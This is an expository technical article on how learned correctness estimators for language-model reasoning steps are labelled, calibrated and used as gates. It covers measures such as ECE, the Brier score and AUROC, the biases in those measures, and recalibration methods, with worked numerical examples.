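# Calibration of Learned Correctness Estimators for Reasoning Steps, and Their Use as Gates

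## Reasoning steps, correctness estimators and gates

Large language models answer hard questions better when they first write out their reasoning. But each token (a word or piece of a word) costs money, and any step can be wrong. A correctness estimator is a learned model that outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a reasoning step, or an answer reached along the way, is correct. A gate compares this number with a threshold and, depending on the result, stops the reasoning, discards a step or requests further attempts.

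An estimator is calibrated if its scores match how often cases are correct, so that about 80% of all cases scored 0.8 are correct. Checking this requires first defining "correct", and researchers have used the same kind of score for quite different events.

### A trace and its intermediate answers

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The problem states that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asks for Allen's age in ten years. The 18 parts of the ratio total 162 years, so each part is 9 years, Allen is 99 now, and the correct answer is 109.

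The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. To find out what it would have answered earlier, Dong and colleagues copied the question and the beginning of the trace, closed the reasoning at that point, added the words "Final answer:" and let the model complete the line. They did this at seven points:

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

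These are intermediate answers, which the model gives to the whole question before its reasoning ends. Each took four or five tokens to produce, and the request doesn't affect the original trace because it works on a copy. The first answer, 99, is Allen's present age. The model had the right answer after 512 tokens and spent the second half of the trace confirming it, so a system that stopped there would have halved the number of reasoning tokens. But a system that stopped as soon as two answers in a row agreed would have stopped at 128 tokens, with 99. A learned estimator has to improve on simple signals like this.

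A trace also has to be divided into steps, and there is no standard way to do it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write one step per line. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, merged paragraphs into much longer chunks, began a new chunk at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and made sure that each chunk contained an intermediate answer. Blank lines are a common delimiter, but Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that they split some solutions into fragments and leave others in long blocks, and had a language model redo the division. A "step score" may therefore cover anything from a single line of algebra to a page, depending on the system.

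### How an estimator produces a number

A process reward model (PRM) reads text. It is usually a fine-tuned language model that takes in the question and the steps so far and scores each step. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts a single token after the end of every step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, insert a special marker after each step and, at that position, take the model's raw scores $z$ for just two words, Yes and No:

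$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

If the raw score for Yes is higher by 2, the result is 0.88. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the layer that predicts words with two linear layers that output one number, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. A PRM of this kind scores a step without using later steps, which a gate requires because those steps don't exist yet at the time of the decision.

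A probe, by contrast, reads hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the reasoning model computes internally at every token. (Dong and colleagues use the word "probe" for their request for an intermediate answer, which is a different thing.) The New York University group behind *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* took the last-layer vector $e$ at the final token of each chunk and passed it through a small network:

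$$p = \sigma(\text{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2)$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the numbers that training adjusts, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. In many cases their search for the best network settled on one with no hidden layer, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A probe adds almost no computation because the reasoning model has already computed its hidden states, whereas a separate PRM requires running another language model over the text. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals and has to be trained anew for each model.

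Some designs fall between the two. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, let the reasoning model score its own steps through a small trained add-on that they switch on only for scoring. The score is again a ratio between two tokens, "+" and "−". The researchers say the score measures confidence in accepting the step and does not estimate the chance of success. More generally, all of these formulas give a number between 0 and 1, whether or not it behaves like a probability.

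### Three events behind one score

A step is valid if it is right given what comes before it. Zheng and colleagues count wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications as errors. Validity becomes less clear after the first mistake. If a solution has found x = 2 where it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and still not lead to the right answer. Many researchers stop labelling at the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) goes further and treats every extension of a faulty partial trace as faulty too. This rule suits reasoning models poorly, because they often notice a mistake and correct it.

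An estimator can also predict whether the current intermediate answer is correct, so that the system would be right if it stopped now. Another quantity it can estimate is the success probability, which *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines as the probability that a given language model, continuing from the partial trace, ends with a correct answer. This probability depends on the model, because a stronger model may reach a correct answer from a trace on which a weaker one fails.

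The age problem is enough to pull the three apart. Take two partial traces, with invented but plausible probabilities:

| The partial trace ends with | Last step is valid | Answer given now is correct | Continuing ends correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One part is 9 years, so Allen is 11 × 9 = 99." | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "One part is 9 years, so Allen is 11 × 9 = 98." | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the upper row the arithmetic is right. A model that has to answer at this point will mostly repeat the last number, 99, and be wrong, but if it may continue, it will nearly always add the ten years. A score of 0.9 for this trace is therefore accurate as a forecast of eventual success, but much too high as an estimate of the chance that the model would be right if it stopped here. For a weaker model given the same text, the forecast might drop to 0.6, although the step is just as valid. In the lower row the last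 step is wrong, but the model corrects the error more often than not.

Real traces show the same separation. Qwen3-32B would have answered 112 after 256 tokens, but the trace ended at 109. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions that reached the correct final answer. The experts found at least one faulty step in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rates may well differ for newer models, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study. Conversely, Xiong and colleagues followed one Qwen3-14B trace whose estimated success probability fell from 0.891 to 0.188, although no single step produced a statistically detectable drop.

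Papers use the name "process reward model" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team reserve it for models that judge the current step, and call models that predict eventual success value models. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that other papers use the name for models that predict success, and Li and colleagues use it that way. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model for both tasks. Some later work on early stopping draws clearer distinctions. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) separates whether an answer forced now would be correct from how likely the reasoning is to end correctly, and *You Only Think Once* (2026) trains one probe for answers already given and another for reasoning still in progress.

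### Where the labels come from

An estimator learns its event from labelled examples, so the method of labelling decides what its score means.

The most direct way to determine whether a step is valid is to have people mark it. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Human marking is expensive, and even experts disagree on hard mathematics. Zheng and colleagues started with three doctoral-level annotators per solution and added up to two more if these disagreed, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators gave the same verdict. Using a large language model to judge each step is cheaper.

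Intermediate answers can be labeled by comparing them with a known reference answer. The New York University group used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each chunk and check it. A shortcut is to label every point in a trace by whether the final answer is correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains its confidence probe this way. This changes the event being predicted, because the label now records how one continuation ended and is therefore a very noisy sample of eventual success.

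Rollouts make this less noisy. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a partial trace, and *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used several per step to label reasoning without human help. Its soft label is the share of rollouts that end correctly, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does. The choice of label strongly affects calibration. Suppose the true success probability is 0.3. At least one of eight rollouts will succeed 94% of the time, so an estimator that fits the hard labels well will output about 0.94 instead of 0.3. Soft labels avoid this bias but are still noisy. With 16 rollouts and a true probability of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.125. Li and colleagues therefore train on the count of successes and have their PRM output both a score and an estimate of how reliable that score is.

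*Math-Shepherd* compared rollout labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K and found 86% agreement with four rollouts per step. Agreement fell with more rollouts, because extra attempts give a bad step more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Agreement is also lower on the harder problems labelled by Lightman's annotators. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated rollouts with seven models, and the hard labels matched the human ones only 61–67% of the time. They call the mismatch noise, arguing that a step's correctness should not depend on which model continues from it. This is surely right for step validity. But a particular model's success probability depends on that model by definition, so labels that mislead a judge of step validity may still be good for estimating that probability, if they are soft and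 made with the right model.

An experiment by the Qwen team fits this reading. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 samples twice, once by rollouts and once with a language model as judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. At finding the first faulty step, the PRM trained on rollout labels scored 40.1 out of 100 and the one trained on judge labels scored 46.5, while a PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. The order reversed when the PRMs had to pick the best of eight complete solutions, with average accuracies of 65.9% for rollout labels, 65.3% for judge labels and 64.9% for human labels. These differences are small, but there is no sign in them that a PRM that is better at detecting faulty steps is also better at selecting final answers.

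### What the gates do

The simplest gate is early exit, which ends the reasoning and returns the current answer once the score passes an upper threshold. For this use, the score should be calibrated against whether that answer is correct. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), stopping when a probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and saved 68% of the tokens.

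A system can also give up on a question, as in *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which adds a lower threshold that ends the reasoning when the model seems unlikely to solve the question within its token limit. This gate requires a forecast of eventual success, because a wrong current answer is a poor reason to stop. On the age problem, stopping for a wrong answer would have ended the reasoning at the first check. A fixed lower threshold would end the reasoning only when confidence falls, so Wang and colleagues change the threshold as the trace grows, and the reasoning continues only if the model's confidence rises on schedule.

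Other gates act on single steps. Xiong and colleagues' system samples a step, then either keeps it or discards it and samples again from the same point, up to a maximum number of rejections. Here the score must distinguish between candidates that share the same question and preceding text. An estimator that has only learned to recognise hard questions is useless for this, however well it performs on a mixed set of problems.

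Finally, a score can set the sampling budget, the number of attempts the system makes at a question or from a partial trace. Park and colleagues estimate the success probability and make more attempts when it is low. The simplest alternative to a learned gate is a static budget, which gives every question the same number of reasoning tokens and needs no estimator.

### Calibration and discrimination

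Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual rate of correctness. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct cases above incorrect ones, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It is usually measured by AUROC, which *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

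An estimator can be well calibrated or rank cases well without doing both. Halving all of a calibrated estimator's scores leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scores too low. If 70% of all cases are correct, an estimator that always outputs 0.7 is calibrated but cannot distinguish correct cases from incorrect ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) makes this point to argue against judging estimators by calibration error alone.

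Some uses of an estimator require only that it rank solutions correctly. Picking the best of eight solutions, for example, works as long as the best one gets the highest score, as Park and colleagues note. Setting a sampling budget also requires accurate probabilities. Suppose the estimator gives a question a success probability of 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, and the goal is a 95% chance of at least one correct attempt. The system makes five attempts, which would be enough if the probability were 0.5. The actual chance that at least one is correct is 41%, and reaching the goal would take 29 attempts.

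## How calibration is measured

Nobody can check a single score for calibration, because an answer with a score of 0.8 turns out either right or wrong. Researchers have to collect many scored cases with known outcomes and compare scores and outcomes in groups. Take an invented test in which an estimator scores 1,000 intermediate answers and, to keep the arithmetic short, uses only three different scores:

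| Score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 645 | 0.645 | |

The lowest score matches the accuracy, and the other two are too high.

### The calibration curve and its average error

Write $p_i$ for the score of case $i$ and $y_i$ for its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The calibration curve gives the accuracy at each score:

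$$c(p) = P(y = 1 \mid \text{score} = p)$$

A calibrated estimator has $c(p) = p$, which is a diagonal line on a plot. The table contains three points of the curve, two of them below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal, $\mathbb{E}\,|c(p) - p|$, taken over the scores the estimator actually gives.

A real estimator rarely gives exactly the same score twice, so the usual method is to sort the cases into $K$ bins of similar scores. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the resulting plot, called a reliability diagram. Each bin has a bar as high as its accuracy, and a line marks the distance to its mean score. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, with mean score $\bar p_k$ and accuracy $\bar y_k$, then

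$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar y_k - \bar p_k\right|$$

With one bin per score, the example gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.05, so the scores differ from the accuracy by five percentage points on average. The absolute values discard the direction of the error. In this example, all of the error comes from scores that are too high, which would lead an early-exit gate to stop on more wrong answers than expected from its threshold. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) also lists the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, as a measure for high-risk uses. In the example it is 0.10.

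The bins can have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Adaptive binning instead sets the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of cases, which makes each weight $n_k/n$ equal to $1/K$. These bins are also called equal-mass bins. The choice matters when an estimator scores most cases close to 1, because equal-width bins then put nearly all the cases in the top bin and leave a handful in each of the others.

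### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins, because they compare every score directly with its outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss. In the example, each of the 360 correct answers with a score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the Brier sum, and each of the 40 wrong answers with that score adds 0.9025. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, the Brier score is 0.171 and the log loss is 0.523.

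The Brier score and the log loss differ mainly in how heavily they penalise confident mistakes. For a wrong answer with a score of 0.95, the penalty is 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under the log loss. At a score of 0.999 the penalties are 1.0 and 6.9, and a single wrong answer with a score of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, ranks the methods by Brier score.

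Both measures are proper, which Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, define as follows: no other score does better on average than the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the answer is correct with probability $q$ and the estimator gives it the score $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

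The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is smallest at $p = q$, so exaggerating confidence never improves the expected score.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares every correct case with every incorrect one and counts ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Big)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect cases, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 645 × 355 = 228,975 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 154,350 of them, and 53,775 are ties, so AUROC is 0.79.

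An estimator can have a high AUROC on a mixed set of questions just by recognising which questions are hard. Suppose a model answers each of two questions ten times, getting question A right nine times and question B right once, and an estimator gives 0.9 to every answer to A and 0.1 to every answer to B. The estimator is perfectly calibrated on these 20 answers and has an AUROC of 0.90, but it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) therefore also computes a within-question AUROC, which compares only answers to the same question and skips questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. The estimator in this example has a within-question AUROC of 0.5.

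### Why a constant score has no calibration error

Now replace the estimator with one that ignores the answers and always outputs 0.645, the overall accuracy:

| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three scores | 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.523 | 0.79 |
| Constant 0.645 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.650 | 0.5 |

The constant estimator has the better ECE, although it is useless as a gate. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports ECE but never uses it to choose between methods.

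The Brier score doesn't fall for the constant, and splitting it into three parts makes the reason visible. If all cases in a group have the same score, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

where $\bar y$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE, and lower is better: 0.4 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.004. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. The group at 0.95 contributes 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.645)² = 0.026 and the group at 0.30 contributes 0.036. The middle group adds almost nothing, because its accuracy of 0.65 is nearly the average. Together they make 0.062. Uncertainty is 0.645 × 0.355 = 0.229,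 and 0.004 − 0.062 + 0.229 = 0.171.

The constant has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. For the three-score estimator, miscalibration adds 0.004 to the Brier score, and separating good answers from bad subtracts 0.062. Perfect recalibration could lower its score only from 0.171 to 0.167. Any further improvement would require an estimator that separates the answers better.

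The uncertainty term depends only on the test set, so Brier scores from different test sets aren't comparable. On a test set where the model answers 95% of the questions correctly, an estimator that always outputs 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.048, far below the 0.171 of the much more informative estimator in the example.

### Calibration error from chance alone

Binned ECE is almost never zero, even for a perfectly calibrated estimator. Suppose a bin holds 30 cases whose true probability of being correct is one half. On average 15 will be correct, but 13 or 17 is quite ordinary. The standard deviation of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.25/30} = 0.091$, and the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that:

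$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar y_k - \bar p_k| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.07$$

Adding more bins of the same kind doesn't reduce the ECE. ECE averages the absolute values of the deviations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and ten such bins still give about 0.07. Only more cases per bin reduce the figure, and halving it takes four times as many.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulation. They drew scores with the distribution of a real image classifier's confidence, drew outcomes with exactly those probabilities, and computed binned ECE with 15 equal-width bins. They repeated this a million times with samples of 200 cases. The true error was zero by construction, but the measured error was consistently large. The bias was worst for the best-calibrated models, and equal-mass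 bins had less of it than equal-width bins on all three image datasets in the study. (Roelofs and colleagues used a squared version of the error, which weights large gaps more heavily.)

They also asked how large a miscalibration has to be before a test can reliably detect it. With fewer than 500 cases, it had to exceed ten percentage points. Detecting two points took more than 10,000 cases. Many evaluations of reasoning models use a few hundred questions, so small differences in published ECE values deserve little weight. The bias in binned ECE can also lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. When Roelofs and colleagues used binned ECE to choose among three methods for each of ten image models, they picked the best method for only three models. With a less biased measure, they picked it for seven.

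Anyone can run the same kind of simulation on an existing test set by keeping the scores, repeatedly drawing random outcomes with those probabilities, and computing ECE each time. For the 1,000 answers in the example, the simulated ECE averages about 0.016. The measured 0.05 is well above that, though the comparison assumes that the answers are independent of one another.

Binning can also underestimate calibration error. Suppose half of the cases in a bin have a score of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.82, and the other half have a score of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.68. Every score is off by 0.10, but the bin's mean score and accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured gap is zero. Narrower bins hide fewer of these errors, but each bin holds fewer cases, so its accuracy estimate is noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

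ECE is also fragile because a small change in scores can change it greatly. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always correct and the other always wrong. An estimator that gives both a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If the scores move to 0.51 for the correct kind and 0.49 for the wrong kind, the estimator becomes more useful, but its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49 because accuracy is 1 at a score of 0.51 and 0 at a score of 0.49. Ten equal-width bins show this jump because they have a boundary at 0.5, but 15 bins put both scores in the same bin and give an ECE of 0.

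These jumps seem to matter less in practice than in theory. Chidambaram and colleagues removed them by adding a little random noise to the scores, and on standard image models the resulting ECE nearly matched binned ECE. An estimator that gives only a few distinct scores is closer to the two-case example than these image models are, so it should be checked separately.

### Estimators with less bias

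Some corrections keep the bins, such as the debiased estimator, which subtracts from each squared gap the amount expected from chance. In the 1,000-answer example, this lowers the reliability term from 0.0040 to 0.0035. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the two methods that did well were this estimator and their own. Their method uses equal-mass bins and keeps increasing their number as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They reason that a true calibration curve should rise, so a dip is probably noise. Their method was less biased for realistic models, while the debiased estimator was less biased for perfectly calibrated ones.

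Smooth calibration error does without bins. Futami and Nitanda define it as

$$\text{smCE} = \sup_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\,(y - p)\big]$$

where $h$ ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. The function $h$ looks for scores at which outcomes are systematically higher or lower than predicted. ECE would allow $h$ to flip from −1 to 1 between neighbouring scores, and the limit on the slope rules this out. In the two-case example with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, $h$ can change by at most 0.02 between the two, and smooth calibration error is only 0.005. In the 1,000-answer example all gaps point the same way, so $h = -1$ everywhere is the best choice and the result is 0.05, the same as ECE. The value from a sample approaches the true one at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$.

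The similarly named SmoothECE applies a moving average to the differences $y - p$. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the width of the averaging window is set equal to the resulting error, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from the observation that calibration error is the improvement that the best possible recalibration would bring. Their estimator splits the test cases into five parts. It fits a recalibration function $\hat g$ on four of them, uses the fifth to measure the improvement, and rotates until every part has had its turn. For the ordinary absolute error, the quantity to average on the held-out part is

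$$\text{sign}\big(\hat g(p_i) - p_i\big)\,(y_i - p_i)$$

The recalibration function $\hat g$ therefore only has to predict whether a score is too high or too low, and the size of the error comes from the held-out outcomes. If $\hat g$ has learned noise, its predictions of direction are no better than chance on new cases, and positive and negative terms cancel. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true error on average, although a single estimate can.

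Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers for tabular data, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for the V-ECE variants. But on test sets of roughly 900 to 10,000 cases, binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins estimated the absolute error about as accurately as V-ECE. Older estimators were better than V-ECE at ranking models by this error, since an upward bias that all models share doesn't change their order. Binned ECE with equal-mass bins is therefore defensible at these sample sizes, though the case for V-ECE is stronger for claiming that an estimator is miscalibrated at all.

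The ranking approach of Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, is the simplest to compute. Sort the cases by score, and multiply each case's difference $y - p$ by that of its neighbour:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)} - p_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)} - p_{(i+1)}\big)$$

Bracketed subscripts indicate the sorted order. Neighbours have almost the same score but independent outcomes. If the score is accurate, each difference (outcome minus score) averages zero, and so does the product of the two. If the score is 0.1 too high, both differences average −0.1 and their product averages 0.01, the squared error. Like V-ECE, the method doesn't overestimate the true value on average. For the 1,000 answers, it gives about 0.0035 if ties are broken at random, the same as the debiased estimator. The basic version assumes that no two scores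 are equal, so estimators with few distinct scores need an extended version.

Chatterjee and Barber also calculated the exact bias of the binned squared error for a perfectly calibrated estimator with evenly spread scores. With $K$ equal-width bins and $n$ cases, the bias is close to $K/(6n)$. Ten bins and 300 cases give 0.0056, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.075. They point out that no method can estimate ECE accurately for every calibration curve, however large the sample, because a sufficiently jagged curve can look smooth on any finite set of cases. Their method requires a curve that doesn't oscillate too much, which is probably true of most trained estimators.

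### Steps from one problem are not independent

All of these calculations treat the cases as independent, but steps from the same trace are not, because they share a question, a model and most of their text. Their successive intermediate answers are also often identical. In the trace about Allen's age, the last three answers were all 109, so their three scores provide little more information than one.

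A standard formula from survey statistics, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, gives the size of the problem. If each problem contributes $m$ cases on average and the correlation between cases from the same problem is $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 100 questions with ten answers each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers are about as informative as 182 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the overall accuracy widens from ±0.03 to ±0.07. If the same factor applies within each group of scores, a perfectly calibrated estimator would have an ECE of about 0.037 by chance alone, instead of 0.016, so the measured 0.05 is much weaker evidence of miscalibration.

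Real corrections can be of this order. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for language-model evaluations with related questions, first as if the questions were independent and then with the groups taken into account. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has each question in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Apart from a small correction for sample size, Miller's formula amounts to adding up the deviations from the overall mean within each group and squaring the totals:

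$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g} D_g^2}$$

Here $D_g$ is the total deviation of group $g$. If the cases in a group tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. The formula works for averages such as accuracy or the Brier score.

Resampling is easier for ECE and AUROC because they aren't simple averages. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the procedure for repeated diagnostic tests on the same pigs, and it also works for reasoning steps. With a test set of 100 problems, each round draws 100 problems with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the steps of every drawn problem and computes the measure. After a thousand rounds, the interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single steps would treat ten nearly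 identical steps as ten independent pieces of evidence, which would usually make the interval too narrow. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias of binned ECE, so the whole interval may be too high.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), a study of early stopping, resamples whole questions 10,000 times and uses each draw for all six of its models, which makes the comparisons between models paired. A draw with many hard questions is hard for every model, so the difference between two models varies less than their separate results. Miller recommends paired comparisons for the same reason.

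All the steps of a problem also have to stay together when researchers divide their data. If some are in the set used for recalibration and others in the test set, the test will make the estimator look better than it is. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* splits its data by question. Researchers also have to choose how to weight the problems. In an average over steps, a 60-step trace counts twelve times as much as a five-step trace, so long traces, which tend to come from hard problems, can dominate the result. Giving each problem the same total weight measures something different, so a study should state which average it uses.

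Clinical data are often grouped by hospital, much as reasoning steps are grouped by problem. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* fits an overall calibration curve and adds a range in which a new hospital's curve is likely to fall. The same method would be useful for evaluating an estimator of reasoning steps across benchmarks or subjects, since a good average curve may combine scores that are too high in geometry with scores that are too low in algebra.

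### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the estimator as it is and passes its scores through a function fitted on labelled cases. Four methods are standard.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature $T$. It converts the score to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides by $T$ and converts back:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls all scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0 and 1. The method uses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. A score of 0.5 never changes, so the method can't correct an estimator whose scores are too high throughout.

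Platt scaling adds a shift $b$, with $p' = \sigma(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b)$, so it can move all scores up or down. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses Platt scaling and fits $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled responses.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of being correct. It fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. Where accuracy falls from one group of scores to the next higher one, it merges the two groups. For example, if only 75 of the 300 answers with a score of 0.75 had been correct, compared with 90 of the 300 with a score of 0.30, both groups would get the pooled value of 0.275. Merging gives different scores the same probability, and because the function can have many steps, it can fit noise when labelled cases are scarce.

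Histogram binning sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. It can represent any shape of calibration curve, but cases in the same bin become indistinguishable, and each bin needs enough cases to estimate its accuracy.

Fitted on the 1,000 answers, the methods give these new scores:

| Method | 0.95 becomes | 0.75 becomes | 0.30 becomes | ECE | Brier score |
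|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.171 |
| Temperature scaling ($T$ = 1.35) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.028 | 0.168 |
| Platt scaling ($a$ = 0.80, $b$ = −0.20) | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Histogram binning, one bin per score | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.167 |

Temperature scaling corrects the top score, removes about half the error in the middle one and miscalibrates the lowest, which was accurate before. AUROC is 0.79 in every row because none of the methods changes the order of the three groups. The zeros for the last two methods mean little because both methods set each score to its group's accuracy in these same 1,000 answers. Any remaining error could only be measured on new answers.

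Flexible calibration methods often do worse than simpler ones on new data. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues tested dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments with tabular data and images. For yes-or-no outcomes, Platt scaling on log-odds and two closely related methods did best on average. Methods based on bins scored well on binned ECE but often made the Brier score worse, and ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a variant that replaces its steps with sloping lines. On one large collection of classical tabular models, no method consistently improved on the original scores. The benchmark includes no language models, so its ranking is only a starting point for estimators of reasoning steps.

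*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applied recalibration to a PRM that scores reasoning about images. The researchers held back 20% of the training data, with labels from 16 rollouts per sample, and used it to fit temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. Their own method, which trains a further network on the same 20%, had a lower Brier score and a lower ECE than all three on each of four benchmarks. Those three methods adjust all cases with the same score in the same way, so they can't correct an estimator that is overconfident on one kind of problem and underconfident on another.

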